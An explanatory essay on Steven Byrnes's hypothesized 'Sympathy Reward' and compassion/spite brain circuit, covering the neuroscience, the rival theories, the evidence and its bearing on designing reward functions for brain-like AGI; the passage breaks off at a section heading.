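# Steven Byrnes's "Sympathy Reward": A Proposed Source of Compassion and Its Use in Brain-Like AGI

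## The question Byrnes is trying to answer

Sympathy Reward is a hypothesized signal in the human brain that makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to be suffering, even if the friend is far away and the person is only imagining how they feel. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, proposed it in November 2025 in *Social drives 1*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He traces a large part of human compassion to this signal, and some human callousness too, because looking away from a suffering friend also makes the bad feeling stop.

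The proposal is part of a longer project. Byrnes has been trying since 2019 to work out how human social instincts operate, meaning the inborn reactions behind compassion, friendship, love, spite and the sense of fairness. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he wrote that a good answer would be pseudocode (an informal sketch of an algorithm) that matches everyday experience, makes evolutionary sense and comes with an explanation of which neurons run it. His account of kindness therefore starts with learning algorithms and brain anatomy.

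### Reinforcement learning in programs and brains

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A programmer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to events, such as plus one for winning a game of chess and minus one for losing. Because the reward often comes long after the move that led to it, the program also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. After each move, the program adds the reward it just received to its new estimate and compares the total with its old estimate. If the total is higher, the game is going better than predicted, so the program raises its estimate of the earlier position and becomes more likely to repeat the move.

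The programmer supplies the reward function, and the program learns the value function from experience. With a different reward function and different data, the same learning algorithm will master Go instead of chess.

Byrnes claims that the human brain runs a version of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. He classes it as "model-based" and "actor-critic". In his account, the brain learns a model of the world and uses it to predict what will happen. An "actor" generates thoughts and plans, and a "critic", the learned value function, estimates how good each one is. This picture fits the well-known finding, noted by a sympathetic essayist in the magazine Asterisk, that some neurons that release dopamine respond much as the error term in reinforcement learning would.

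Whether the brain does reinforcement learning depends a good deal on the definition. Byrnes uses the term in the old psychological sense, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's 1898 law of effect. For example, a child who touches a hot stove probably won't do it again. The brain may not meet the stricter definition in current AI textbooks, where reward usually depends on the state of the world and the action taken. In Byrnes's model, reward also depends on what the animal is thinking. This difference matters a great deal for sympathy, because people can feel for a friend on another continent with their eyes shut.

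### A part that learns and a part that steers

If the brain has a reward function, some part of the brain must contain it. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the second post of an introductory series he began in 2022, Byrnes divides the brain into regions that have to learn before they become useful and those that don't.

More than 90 percent of the brain by volume belongs to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum and amygdala deeper inside, and the cerebellum at the back. He says these regions "learn from scratch", meaning that early in life their output helps the animal no more often than random output would. He compares them to the ability to remember, which is valuable even though a newborn has nothing yet to recall. Learning from scratch differs from the old idea of a blank slate because the genome still provides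 the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, though not what they learn.

The remaining tenth or less, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes it with a term from software engineering, "business logic", which means code that implements particular practical requirements. Tax software, for example, might contain a rule to attach a certain form if the company is in California. On his account, the genome contains similar rules. One produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. The subsystem gets its name from the rewards, which steer what the rest of the brain learns. Squirrel and human cortexes may run rather similar algorithms,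 but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards social success, among other things.

The Steering Subsystem also has its own senses. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. In mice, the superior colliculus has an inborn detector for an expanding dark blob overhead, which usually means a bird. The detector connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex on the visual cortex. The visual cortex may well learn to recognize such blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so.

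This account somewhat resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a new, intelligent brain sits on top of an old reptilian one. Byrnes acknowledges this but rejects the theory's evolutionary story, since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple forms of both subsystems.

Byrnes says it is hard to establish how many neuroscientists would accept the division. He thinks most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. Among those who have taken a position, he thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George probably agree with him. Hawkins and George describe old and new brains in a similar way. The closest match to his view that he has found is a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms, *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. Most evolutionary psychologists, including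 Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, take the opposing view that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a probabilistic program would probably disagree with Byrnes too.

The evidence is suggestive but uneven. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Byrnes would expect this, but experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and by three months an infant has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. A separate argument is based on the size of the genome. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less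 than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If the local wiring is random, whatever part of the brain receives the output has to learn what it means.

Byrnes himself is confident mostly because, for years, he has assumed learning from scratch, tried to explain one fact of psychology after another, and kept finding explanations that satisfy him. That is a reasonable way to come to trust a framework, but nobody else can easily check it.

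The Asterisk essayist also cites researchers outside this circle. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A region full of specific inborn rules should need many specialized parts, so the result supports the Steering Subsystem half of the theory. It is much weaker evidence on whether the cortex starts without content. The essayist endorses the general picture but still calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

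### Reward, innate drive and desire

Byrnes distinguishes between rewards, innate drives and desires, which everyday speech confuses. He uses "reward" for a signal inside the brain, though many scientific papers would use it for something like the cheese a hungry mouse eats. Eating the cheese causes several of these signals. An innate drive is the circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces them, in this case the circuitry of hunger. A desire is something the mouse learns. Its concept of cheese was active just before the reward arrived, so the learning algorithm gives that concept the credit, and from then on cheese seems good as an end in itself.

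Rewards can have either sign. A negative reward, in this usage, is a punishment, and the matching desire is a dislike.

Desires last only as long as rewards keep reinforcing them. Someone who tries a favorite activity and finds it wholly miserable and embarrassing may try it once more, but probably not ten more times. Suppose a child came to want a friend's happiness by accident, because the idea of a friend's pleasure resembles the idea of her own. She would soon learn the difference from experience, since she tastes nothing when her friend eats ice cream, and the wish would fade. Byrnes reasons that if people go on caring about their friends for decades, some part of the reward function must keep reinforcing that care.

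Sympathy Reward is Byrnes's name for the rewards that come when a friend seems to feel pleasure or displeasure. He explicitly says that, unlike hunger, it is not an innate drive. Innate drives are hard to put into words because their circuits respond to hormones and other internal signals, not to familiar ideas such as "friend". To describe a drive in human terms, he suggests listing every thought and situation that makes it emit rewards over an actual person's life. The list will fall into loose clusters, and Sympathy Reward refers to the rewards in one of them.

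The circuit behind Sympathy Reward, which Byrnes calls the "compassion / spite circuit", also produces other clusters. Approval Reward comes when the friend is also thinking about the person who receives the reward, and it makes people want their friends to like and admire them. With enemies, the same circuit makes people welcome the enemy's suffering and want to pick a fight. On this account, a neuroscientist looking for a separate sympathy circuit would therefore not find one.

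The choice of name is not very important. Byrnes hesitated between "sympathy", "empathy" and "compassion", and chose "sympathy" without much conviction because each word already has dozens of incompatible technical definitions.

### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes's work on social instincts is mainly about a puzzle that the two-part brain creates. In his example, Jun tells him that Xiu thinks he is cute, and he is pleased. For that to happen, something in his hypothalamus or brainstem has to emit a reward. But the scene contains nothing that an inborn detector could pick up, such as a smell, a dark blob or a scream. The news consists entirely of learned ideas: who Jun is, who Xiu is, what "cute" means, and the fact that one person can report another's opinion.

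Those ideas are in the cortex, which built them by finding patterns in sensory input, then patterns among those patterns. None of them has a label. Byrnes imagines the entries as something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A circuit that the genome laid down before birth can't tell that such an entry concerns a person, let alone a person's good opinion. Nor can it tell that an entry concerns someone's pain. A friend's scream might trigger an inborn reaction, but a text message about a bad scan result can upset the reader just as much, even though the cortex represents it as one more unlabeled pattern.

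The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to the things they stand for. In Byrnes's version, the symbols are learned concepts, and the innate circuits must be connected to them well enough to produce the right reaction.

Neither genetic wiring nor learning alone answers the question, as Byrnes explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. The genome can't wire the relevant neurons to the relevant circuit, because which neurons come to represent Xiu depends on the life the person has led. The brain may learn the connection, but a learning algorithm needs a teaching signal to mark its guesses as right or wrong, which leaves the question of where the brain gets a reliable signal that a friend is in pain.

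As a third way out, Byrnes acknowledges that the puzzle might have no solution because its premise, that the cortex learns from scratch, is false. If evolution built a concept of other people and their feelings into the cortex, as believers in innate modules might hold, the genome could specify connections to it at a fixed location, and much of the difficulty would disappear. The difficulty of the puzzle therefore depends on how far learning from scratch is true. Byrnes keeps the premise and proposes the compassion / spite circuit as a solution.

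A senior funder of AI safety work once confidently told Byrnes that people reason their way to justice and kindness, which would mean that social motives don't need an innate circuit. Byrnes answers in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) with a thought experiment about MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by reinforcement learning. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. The comparison assumes that the brain resembles MuZero in the relevant way, which is part of what the funder would dispute, but it does show that the ability to plan does not supply goals by itself.

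Animal research gives more direct support. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. So the hypothalamus can produce social motives, but mouse studies can't show how the human hypothalamus would respond to gossip.

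### Why an AI safety researcher asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do everything human intelligence can do. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical AGI that runs on algorithms similar to the brain's, and therefore uses some new form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Its programmers would have to write its reward function. The wrong one could leave the AGI indifferent to whether people live or die, so the programmers might want to know which rewards make people kind.

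Byrnes does not expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to develop into AGI, but many AI researchers do. If they are right, the Asterisk essayist concedes, this model of the brain has little to contribute to AI safety. Its account of human beings would be unaffected.

Byrnes completed the fifteen posts of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which set out the two subsystems and the grounding problem, in May 2022 and revised them substantially in January 2026. He published the sketch of the compassion / spite circuit in November 2024. In November 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2* connected the circuit to ordinary life, covering Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward respectively. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, considers how an AGI's designers should use these ideas. Byrnes is less confident in the later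 parts of the argument. In the 2024 sketch he called the general background "rock-solid" in his own mind and the specific social circuits "much more new and speculative", and he published the 2026 notes as a set of ideas in great need of scrutiny.

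## How the proposed circuit turns another's feelings into reward

The compassion / spite circuit has to solve the grounding problem for ideas about what another person is feeling. Byrnes's solution, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts with the brain's reliable teaching signal for its owner's feelings. The Steering Subsystem directly registers the owner's pain, so a learning circuit can use that signal to find the cortex's concept of pain. Later, the same learning circuit will respond when someone else's pain brings the concept to mind. The rest of the mechanism separates the two cases and turns the second into a reward.

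### Detecting another person

The first component is a set of innate detectors for members of one's own species. In humans, they respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Byrnes puts the visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus and the auditory ones in the inferior colliculus, both in the brainstem. The detectors are crude, and the visual ones probably pick up simple patterns of blobs and motion, so they will miss some people and respond to some objects. He is confident that they exist because nearly all animals behave differently toward their own species, such as when mating, fighting, raising young or huddling.

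Any of these detectors can switch on the "thinking of a conspecific" flag in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes renamed the flag the "social attention reflex" in the May 2026 revision of the post, but its role is much the same.

The flag also has to come on when nobody is there, or people would not react to news about absent friends. In Byrnes's proposal, a short-term predictor switches it on. This learning circuit receives activity from the cortex, predicts an innate reaction, and corrects itself according to whether the reaction occurs. After a few encounters with spiders, for example, one such predictor links the concept of a spider to a jump in arousal. Its output can then trigger the reaction by itself, which is why people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them. Another predictor learns which thoughts accompany the flag, and eventually the thought of a friend is enough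 to switch the flag on.

Such a predictor might easily learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the person could end up afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the spider detector prevents this by pulling the person's eyes and thoughts to the spider before the predictor updates. One reader objected that nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes after seeing a spider on one. Byrnes replied that they do, but usually too slightly to notice, and that a few uneventful encounters with other bikes would erase the effect.

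### Reading a feeling as someone else's

Interoception is the sense of one's own bodily state, including pain, temperature and arousal. The cortex builds concepts from these sensations, as it does from sights and sounds, and a short-term predictor learns which concepts go with actual pleasure or displeasure. Byrnes proposes that this predictor always produces output but learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body.

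When the flag comes on, it interrupts a person's attention to their own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the feeling concepts in the cortex don't have to match the body's actual state, so they shift to whatever best fits the rest of the thought. Since the thought is about somebody else, they represent how the other person seems to feel.

In a comment under the post, Byrnes gives the example of a smile. Someone who has often smiled while feeling pleasure will have linked the two concepts. When she sees a friend smile, the flag comes on, her attention leaves her own body, and the concept of smiling weakly activates the concept of pleasure. The predictor, which learned from her own pleasure, responds to that concept. If both the predictor's output and the flag are active, a gate in the Steering Subsystem produces a new signal that the other person seems pleased. The same arrangement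 works for displeasure.

Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he says the phrase may be too grand. The thought of Zoe, his usual example, only has to bring the idea of stress to the observer's mind; the observer need not imagine being her. The mechanism works only for feelings, because the Steering Subsystem has innate signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps. It has none for saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at one.

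The proposal depends heavily on how far the cortex's concept of one's own happiness overlaps with its concept of someone else's. One reader doubted that "she's happy" has much in common with actually being happy, and suggested that innate detectors for facial expressions would be more reliable. Byrnes compared the overlap to the shared idea of juggling in "I am juggling" and "you are juggling". He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so those intuitions can't depend mainly on reading faces. This is a good argument against a theory based only on faces, but it doesn't rule out innate detectors for other cues, such as tone of voice.

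### Friend, enemy and arousal

The gate's output becomes a reward only after two adjustments. The first is the friend/enemy parameter, which sets the reward's sign. A friend's apparent pleasure produces positive reward and their displeasure produces negative reward, while for an enemy the signs are reversed. An extremely negative setting means the person should be attacked right now.

Byrnes is unsure how the brain calculates this parameter. He suggests that someone who is often present when good things happen, such as getting food when hungry, gradually becomes a friend. He also expects that the brain has two groups of cells that inhibit each other, one for "friend" and one for "enemy", because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness this way. If so, a person could feel more or less friendly toward someone but could not feel fully friendly and fully hostile at once. In the comments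 on *Social drives 1*, he proposes that mixed feelings are quick alternations between the two. Someone who says that Genghis Khan was a catastrophe but a talented leader may switch mid-sentence from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend.

The second adjustment is phasic arousal, a brief jump in the observer's own arousal on noticing the other person. The jump is larger when more seems to be at stake. Byrnes feels warmly toward both his neighbor and his boss, but his boss's moods affect him more. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, probably controls this arousal, and its activity can rise and fall within half a second.

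The following shorthand simplifies Byrnes's diagrams:

reward = flag × friend/enemy × arousal × apparent pleasure

Byrnes gives no numbers, and the ones in this table are invented. In each case the other person seems moderately unhappy.

| Other person | Flag | Friend/enemy | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Neighbor | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
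| Enemy | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The boss's unhappiness is four times as unpleasant as the neighbor's, though both are friends, and the enemy's unhappiness is pleasant. If the flag were 0, no one's unhappiness would have any effect. Byrnes also thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which simple multiplication leaves out. A person might feel overwhelmed by an important stranger's praise even though the formula gives a large positive reward.

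### Four kinds of reward

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | Other person is thinking about something else | Other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the observer wants the friend to be happy | Approval Reward: the observer wants the friend to like and admire them |
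| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the observer wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: the observer wants to pick a fight |

The circuit has no input for what the other person is thinking about, so Byrnes explains the difference between the columns by timing. He thinks the brainstem has an innate detector for eye contact, and that animals have long needed something similar, since a mouse should run when a fox turns toward it. When Zoe looks the observer in the eye, the observer's detector fires strongly, and at that moment Zoe is almost certainly thinking about the observer. The circuit therefore tends to pick up her feelings when they are about the observer. The same thing happens when she walks up and says "hey". After many such moments, the observer comes to want Zoe's good opinion. When the observer hears Zoe laughing with someone else across the room, the same circuit produces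 Sympathy Reward.

This might explain why some people care much more about being admired than about others' happiness, or the reverse. Someone who hardly notices people at the edge of their vision, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would get plenty of practice at Approval Reward and little at Sympathy Reward. Byrnes guesses that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, reacting readily to people in the distance but finding eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

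A single circuit for so many motives is elegant, but Byrnes acknowledges that evolution could equally well have produced two, three or seven. He has since retreated somewhat in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he says that different groups of cells probably handle the friend and enemy rows, and that only the two columns are unified.

### Feeling for someone out of sight

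Byrnes uses a hidden spider to illustrate why sympathy for a distant friend poses a problem for ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose someone sees a large spider and then closes her eyes. The spider is still dangerous, but her innate detector no longer responds to it. Her value function might treat the hidden spider as bad for a while, because it resembles the visible one. But if no negative reward follows, the value function will correct itself, and she will learn that closing her eyes solves the problem.

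Byrnes's alternative is upstream generalization, which happens inside the reward function. A short-term predictor recognizes the idea of a nearby spider and triggers a real negative reward, even though she can't see it. The value function has no error to correct, so she keeps treating the hidden spider as bad. In the same way, the thought of a friend in hospital can switch on the flag and produce real negative reward. The reward can also come late. If someone realizes an hour after a confusing conversation that an important person was complimenting them, they feel the pleasure when they realize it.

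### Whether empathy needs its own circuit

A simpler theory leaves out most of this circuit. Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises by default from the way mammals learn.

He starts from the premise that the brain receives only a few kinds of basic reward but has to judge an enormous range of situations. It therefore learns a reward model, which estimates how rewarding a situation will be from the cortex's description of it. (Byrnes says this is roughly what he calls the learned value function.) The cortex uses many of the same concepts for oneself and for other people, since separate sets would need about twice the storage and twice the data. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" therefore have similar descriptions. A reward model that generalizes smoothly will give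 both a low value, so even an animal with purely selfish basic rewards will dislike another's pain. On this view, empathy begins as a generalization error, which evolution may then strengthen toward offspring and suppress toward rivals.

Millidge predicts that people empathize more with those who resemble them. He cites studies in which people empathize more with their own group and with species more closely related to humans. But the detectors Byrnes proposes for human faces and voices would probably produce much the same pattern, so these findings don't favor either theory.

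Byrnes agrees that the concepts overlap but thinks the resulting empathy would soon fade, like the child's accidental wish for her friend's happiness, because the predicted reward never arrives. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) compares one's own happiness and a friend's to tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but the expectation hardly matters after the first bite. Adults can tell their own happiness from a friend's at least as easily as tofu from feta.

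This reply is strong for harmful mistakes but weaker for nearly harmless ones. Many adults still flinch when they see somebody punched in the stomach, though the blow never reaches them. Byrnes accepts this example and explains it with rough arithmetic. If a flash at the edge of vision comes before a punch only 2 percent of the time, it is still worth tensing every time, because 50 needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury. The brain should therefore learn only weakly from such false alarms, so some second-hand reactions can last for years without a dedicated circuit. But compassion can lead people to give up a career or submit to torture, and it is hard to see how an uncorrected flinch could produce that.

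Alternatively, the prediction may be correct. One reader pointed out that in a very social species, a companion's happiness often leads to food and safety for oneself. Byrnes replied that such kindness would end when circumstances changed, just as people who never drove as children start driving once they are old enough. He also noted that teenagers are notorious for caring little about their parents' well-being, even while they still depend on them.

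Byrnes's own theory faces a version of the same problem. His pleasure predictor also responds when its owner feels no pleasure, and it would learn to stop if he didn't assume that its learning rate falls to zero at those moments. Millidge could make the same assumption. He had already suggested in a comment that another brain region might determine whether the empathy concerns a friend or an enemy, and then issue a real reward of the appropriate sign. Both theories need something like this to explain schadenfreude, since a simple mistake in generalization would make an enemy's pain unpleasant. Byrnes's reply therefore shows that strong, lasting empathy needs something to protect or reinforce it, but not that the compassion / spite circuit does so.

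### Evidence from animals and people

Byrnes cites two experiments showing that rats, whose social lives are much simpler than humans', also help each other. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) put one rat in a restraining tube and let another open the door. Rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain, unless they had previously lived with a rat of that strain. A friend/enemy parameter would produce this kind of selectivity, which depends on experience. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) used a maze in which a rat got food whichever arm it chose, but only one arm also fed its partner. The rats tended to choose the arm that fed both.

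In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says that neither result requires his circuit. Rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and the sound alone might trigger an innate reward. He also found no evidence that rats make flexible plans to harm rats they dislike, rather than just threatening or attacking them, so rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

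Millidge cites other experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive electric shocks, and refused to pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. He also describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Their brains initially responded to the pain of both groups, but the response to the other group's pain then weakened while the response to their own group's pain grew. Millidge reads this as automatic empathy followed by learned suppression. The finding would also fit Byrnes's theory if the friend/enemy parameter took a moment to settle.

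Medical Xpress (2022) reported that a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus signals whether an animal is with others or alone. Byrnes cites work on loneliness by Liu and colleagues (2025), but he assigns loneliness to a separate circuit. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* proposes that rank, memory, social context and past isolation affect whether an animal finds an encounter good or bad. This is compatible with something like the friend/enemy parameter. But an animal could want company, and even prefer some companions to others, without reacting to how they feel. None of this research tests the gate that is supposed to identify another's pleasure or pain.

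Sociopathy offers a possible test of the circuit in humans. Byrnes favors the simple theory that sociopathy comes from innately low arousal. Because arousal multiplies the circuit's output, sociopaths would get little reward from anyone's feelings, while hunger and most other drives would work normally. In the shorthand above, if arousal toward the boss fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the reward would shrink from −0.4 to −0.05.

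Millidge attributes psychopathy to a faulty reward model, rather than to a lack of empathy in an otherwise normal person. He points to blunted emotions in general, poor learning from punishment and an underactive amygdala. Byrnes's account fits best if the deficit is mainly social. But in the 2024 post, Byrnes finds it plausible that arousal amplifies every kind of reward, good or bad. If so, low arousal should dull nonsocial pleasures and pains as well, and his explanation would be much more like Millidge's.

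### Looking for the cells

Nobody has identified the cells that would carry the flag, the friend/enemy parameter or the gate's output. Byrnes would look for the flag first in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which has many small cell groups involved in social behavior, but he says he has no particular insight into where it is.

Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors, the flag and the short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and is least sure of the compassion / spite circuit built on them. Earlier in 2024, in *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?*, he tried to explain the mechanism by where a person's attention is located in space, an idea he has since abandoned.

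Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments could settle whether his theory is right. One reader suggested measuring people's cheek and brow muscles while they thought about the admirable and blameworthy sides of the same person, to see whether the two reactions alternate. Byrnes answered that nobody would know what the subjects were thinking, or how their expressions corresponded to his hypothetical signals. He gave a similar answer about stage fright. If anxious speakers looked at the audience more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. This means that much of the everyday behavior the theory explains can't count as strong evidence for it.

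Anatomical evidence should be harder to reinterpret. Byrnes proposes finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing where its outputs go, and studying each destination as a candidate for the flag. The cells that make up the flag should also receive signals from the detectors for voices and touch, and should become active when the animal encounters another of its kind. A connectome, or complete wiring map of a brain, could speed up the search. Byrnes thinks that a mouse connectome is years rather than decades away, and that with enough funding researchers could map a human brain well before anyone builds AGI.

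## Why the same reward can produce compassion and dehumanization

Sympathy Reward most directly makes people want to help a friend who is in pain, because helping her brings relief. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that people who relieve someone's suffering often feel better afterward than they did before the problem came up, which relief alone wouldn't explain. He attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, because other people admire helping.

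Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward also draws people to general moral principles, such as that we should try to prevent any sentient being from suffering. In his account, people assess a principle by thinking it over and noticing whether it seems appealing. Many innate drives affect how appealing it seems, but he suspects Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward matter most.

Byrnes partly disagrees with the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose 2016 book *Against Empathy* argues that empathy is a poor guide to doing good and recommends "rational compassion" instead. Byrnes accepts most of Bloom's practical advice. He agrees that people should be more impartial and weigh costs against benefits more often, since someone who badly wants to make one person feel better right now may harm somebody else, or leave that person worse off later. But he rejects Bloom's claim that rational compassion is independent of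 empathy. Someone who calculates how to prevent the most suffering must already want to prevent suffering, and Byrnes thinks this desire comes largely from Sympathy Reward and the rest from Approval Reward.

Bloom and Byrnes may disagree less than it seems, because Bloom mainly criticizes the experience of sharing another person's feelings, while Byrnes's circuit requires only that the observer register that someone seems unhappy. They still differ over where the wish to help comes from. If Byrnes is right, people with very weak Sympathy Reward should find impartial kindness unappealing unless it wins them approval.

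### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes calls it a "false negative" when a being that warrants sympathy doesn't trigger it, as when a slaveholder is indifferent to a slave's suffering. He takes no position on whether there is an objective fact about which beings warrant sympathy. He lists five ways a false negative can happen, and each changes one term of the shorthand formula, in which reward is the product of the flag, the friend/enemy parameter, arousal and apparent pleasure. The table starts with the unhappy boss from the earlier example, whose mood gave the observer a reward of −0.4, and its numbers are again invented.

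| What the observer does | Term that changes | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about something else | Flag: 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Thinks about the boss, but not as a person | Flag: 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Sees the boss as an enemy | Friend/enemy: 1 to −1 | +0.4 |
| Sees the boss as unimportant | Arousal: 0.8 to 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Wrongly believes the boss is fine | Apparent pleasure: −0.5 to 0 | 0 |
| Helps until the boss really is fine | Apparent pleasure: −0.5 to 0 | 0 |

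An observer can think about a person without switching on the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes suggests that this happens when the observer concentrates on the person's deformities instead of their face, or has a gut sense of them as an automaton with no desires of their own.

The last two rows are identical because the circuit responds to how the boss seems to feel. Convincing oneself that he is fine brings the same reward as helping him, and is usually much easier.

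### Why people look away, and why they help

Byrnes's central argument about callousness is that another person's suffering produces negative reward, and the brain learns to do whatever makes negative reward stop. Helping the person stops it, but so does any of the five failures.

In Byrnes's model, the brain selects thoughts much as it selects actions, by how good they seem. Suppose a man has a friend who is seriously ill. Upstream generalization makes the mere thought of her unpleasant, so closing the door of her hospital room won't make him feel better unless he also stops thinking about her. If he turns on the television and the bad feeling goes away, he will be quicker to turn it on next time. He may also find himself thinking that she has plenty of other visitors, or that she brought the illness on herself by smoking. These thoughts keep coming back because they feel better than the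 alternative, even if he never decided to be callous.

Byrnes finds it easy to explain why people look away from suffering, but he is more puzzled that they sometimes don't. He offers several reasons. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person. Anxiety can pull a person's attention back to a problem they would rather forget. Love, or a general drive to think about others and spend time with them, may also keep people close to a suffering friend.

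Sympathy Reward does not by itself predict whether someone will help. Byrnes has compared the choice to finding litter in a park. People might pick up a single piece, but if they find a whole dumpster's worth, they will probably go to another part of the park. Similarly, the more overwhelming another person's distress feels, the more tempting it is to shut that person out. This implies that some of the people who help least may be those who feel the most, and that they would be hard to distinguish from people who feel nothing by watching how they behave.

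### Indifference and cruelty

The word "dehumanization" often covers both indifference to a victim's pain and enjoyment of it. Byrnes uses it for all five failures, but his formula separates the two. If the observer does not see the victim as a person, the flag is off and the reward is zero, so the observer neither pities the victim nor enjoys the pain. To enjoy it, the observer must see the victim as both a person, which turns the flag on, and an enemy, which makes the friend/enemy parameter negative.

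This distinction bears on a dispute about why people commit atrocities. Many psychologists have held that they do so partly because they see their victims as less than human. The psychologist Harriet Over questioned this in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021). She pointed out that propagandists who compare a group to vermin often also call its members criminals or traitors, and these accusations make sense only if the victims are human.

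Byrnes's account can accommodate much of this criticism. Perpetrators who humiliate their victims, or want them to know why they are suffering, are treating them as people with feelings. On his account this is spite, and dehumanization would tend to weaken it. Dehumanization would better explain the behavior of a clerk who schedules deportation trains, or of a public that doesn't ask where the trains go.

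But propagandists often call people both vermin and traitors in the same speech. Byrnes could say that listeners switch rapidly between the two views, or that fear and disgust motivate people to kill "vermin" without involving the social circuit. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it difficult to name an atrocity that the theory couldn't explain. A more useful prediction is that getting people to see an enemy as a machine should reduce both their pity for him and their pleasure in his pain.

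### Brain responses to fair and unfair players

There is some independent evidence that people react differently to the pain of those they dislike. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006), Singer, Seymour and colleagues had 16 men and 16 women play a money game with two actors. The volunteers could trust an actor by sending points, which tripled in value on the way. One actor returned a generous amount and the other returned little. Each volunteer then lay in a brain scanner between the two actors, while colored arrows showed which of the three was about to get a painful or a mild electric shock to the hand.

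When the fair player was in pain, both men and women had more activity in the fronto-insular cortex, a region that also responds to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the women's response was slightly weaker, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the men's response disappeared. The men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge.

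The men's results look rather like a change of sign in the friend/enemy parameter, caused by a short game with a stranger, but one detail fits less well. Byrnes's circuit has to register that an enemy is in pain before it can produce enjoyment of that pain. If the fronto-insular cortex is what registers the pain, the men should have had nothing to enjoy. The activity there might instead reflect the unpleasantness that follows when a friend is in pain, in which case there is no conflict. The experiment can't settle this. Singer and colleagues also cautioned that the sex difference needed confirmation, and that a physical punishment may have suited men better than a financial or psychological one would have.

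### Choosing to avoid empathy

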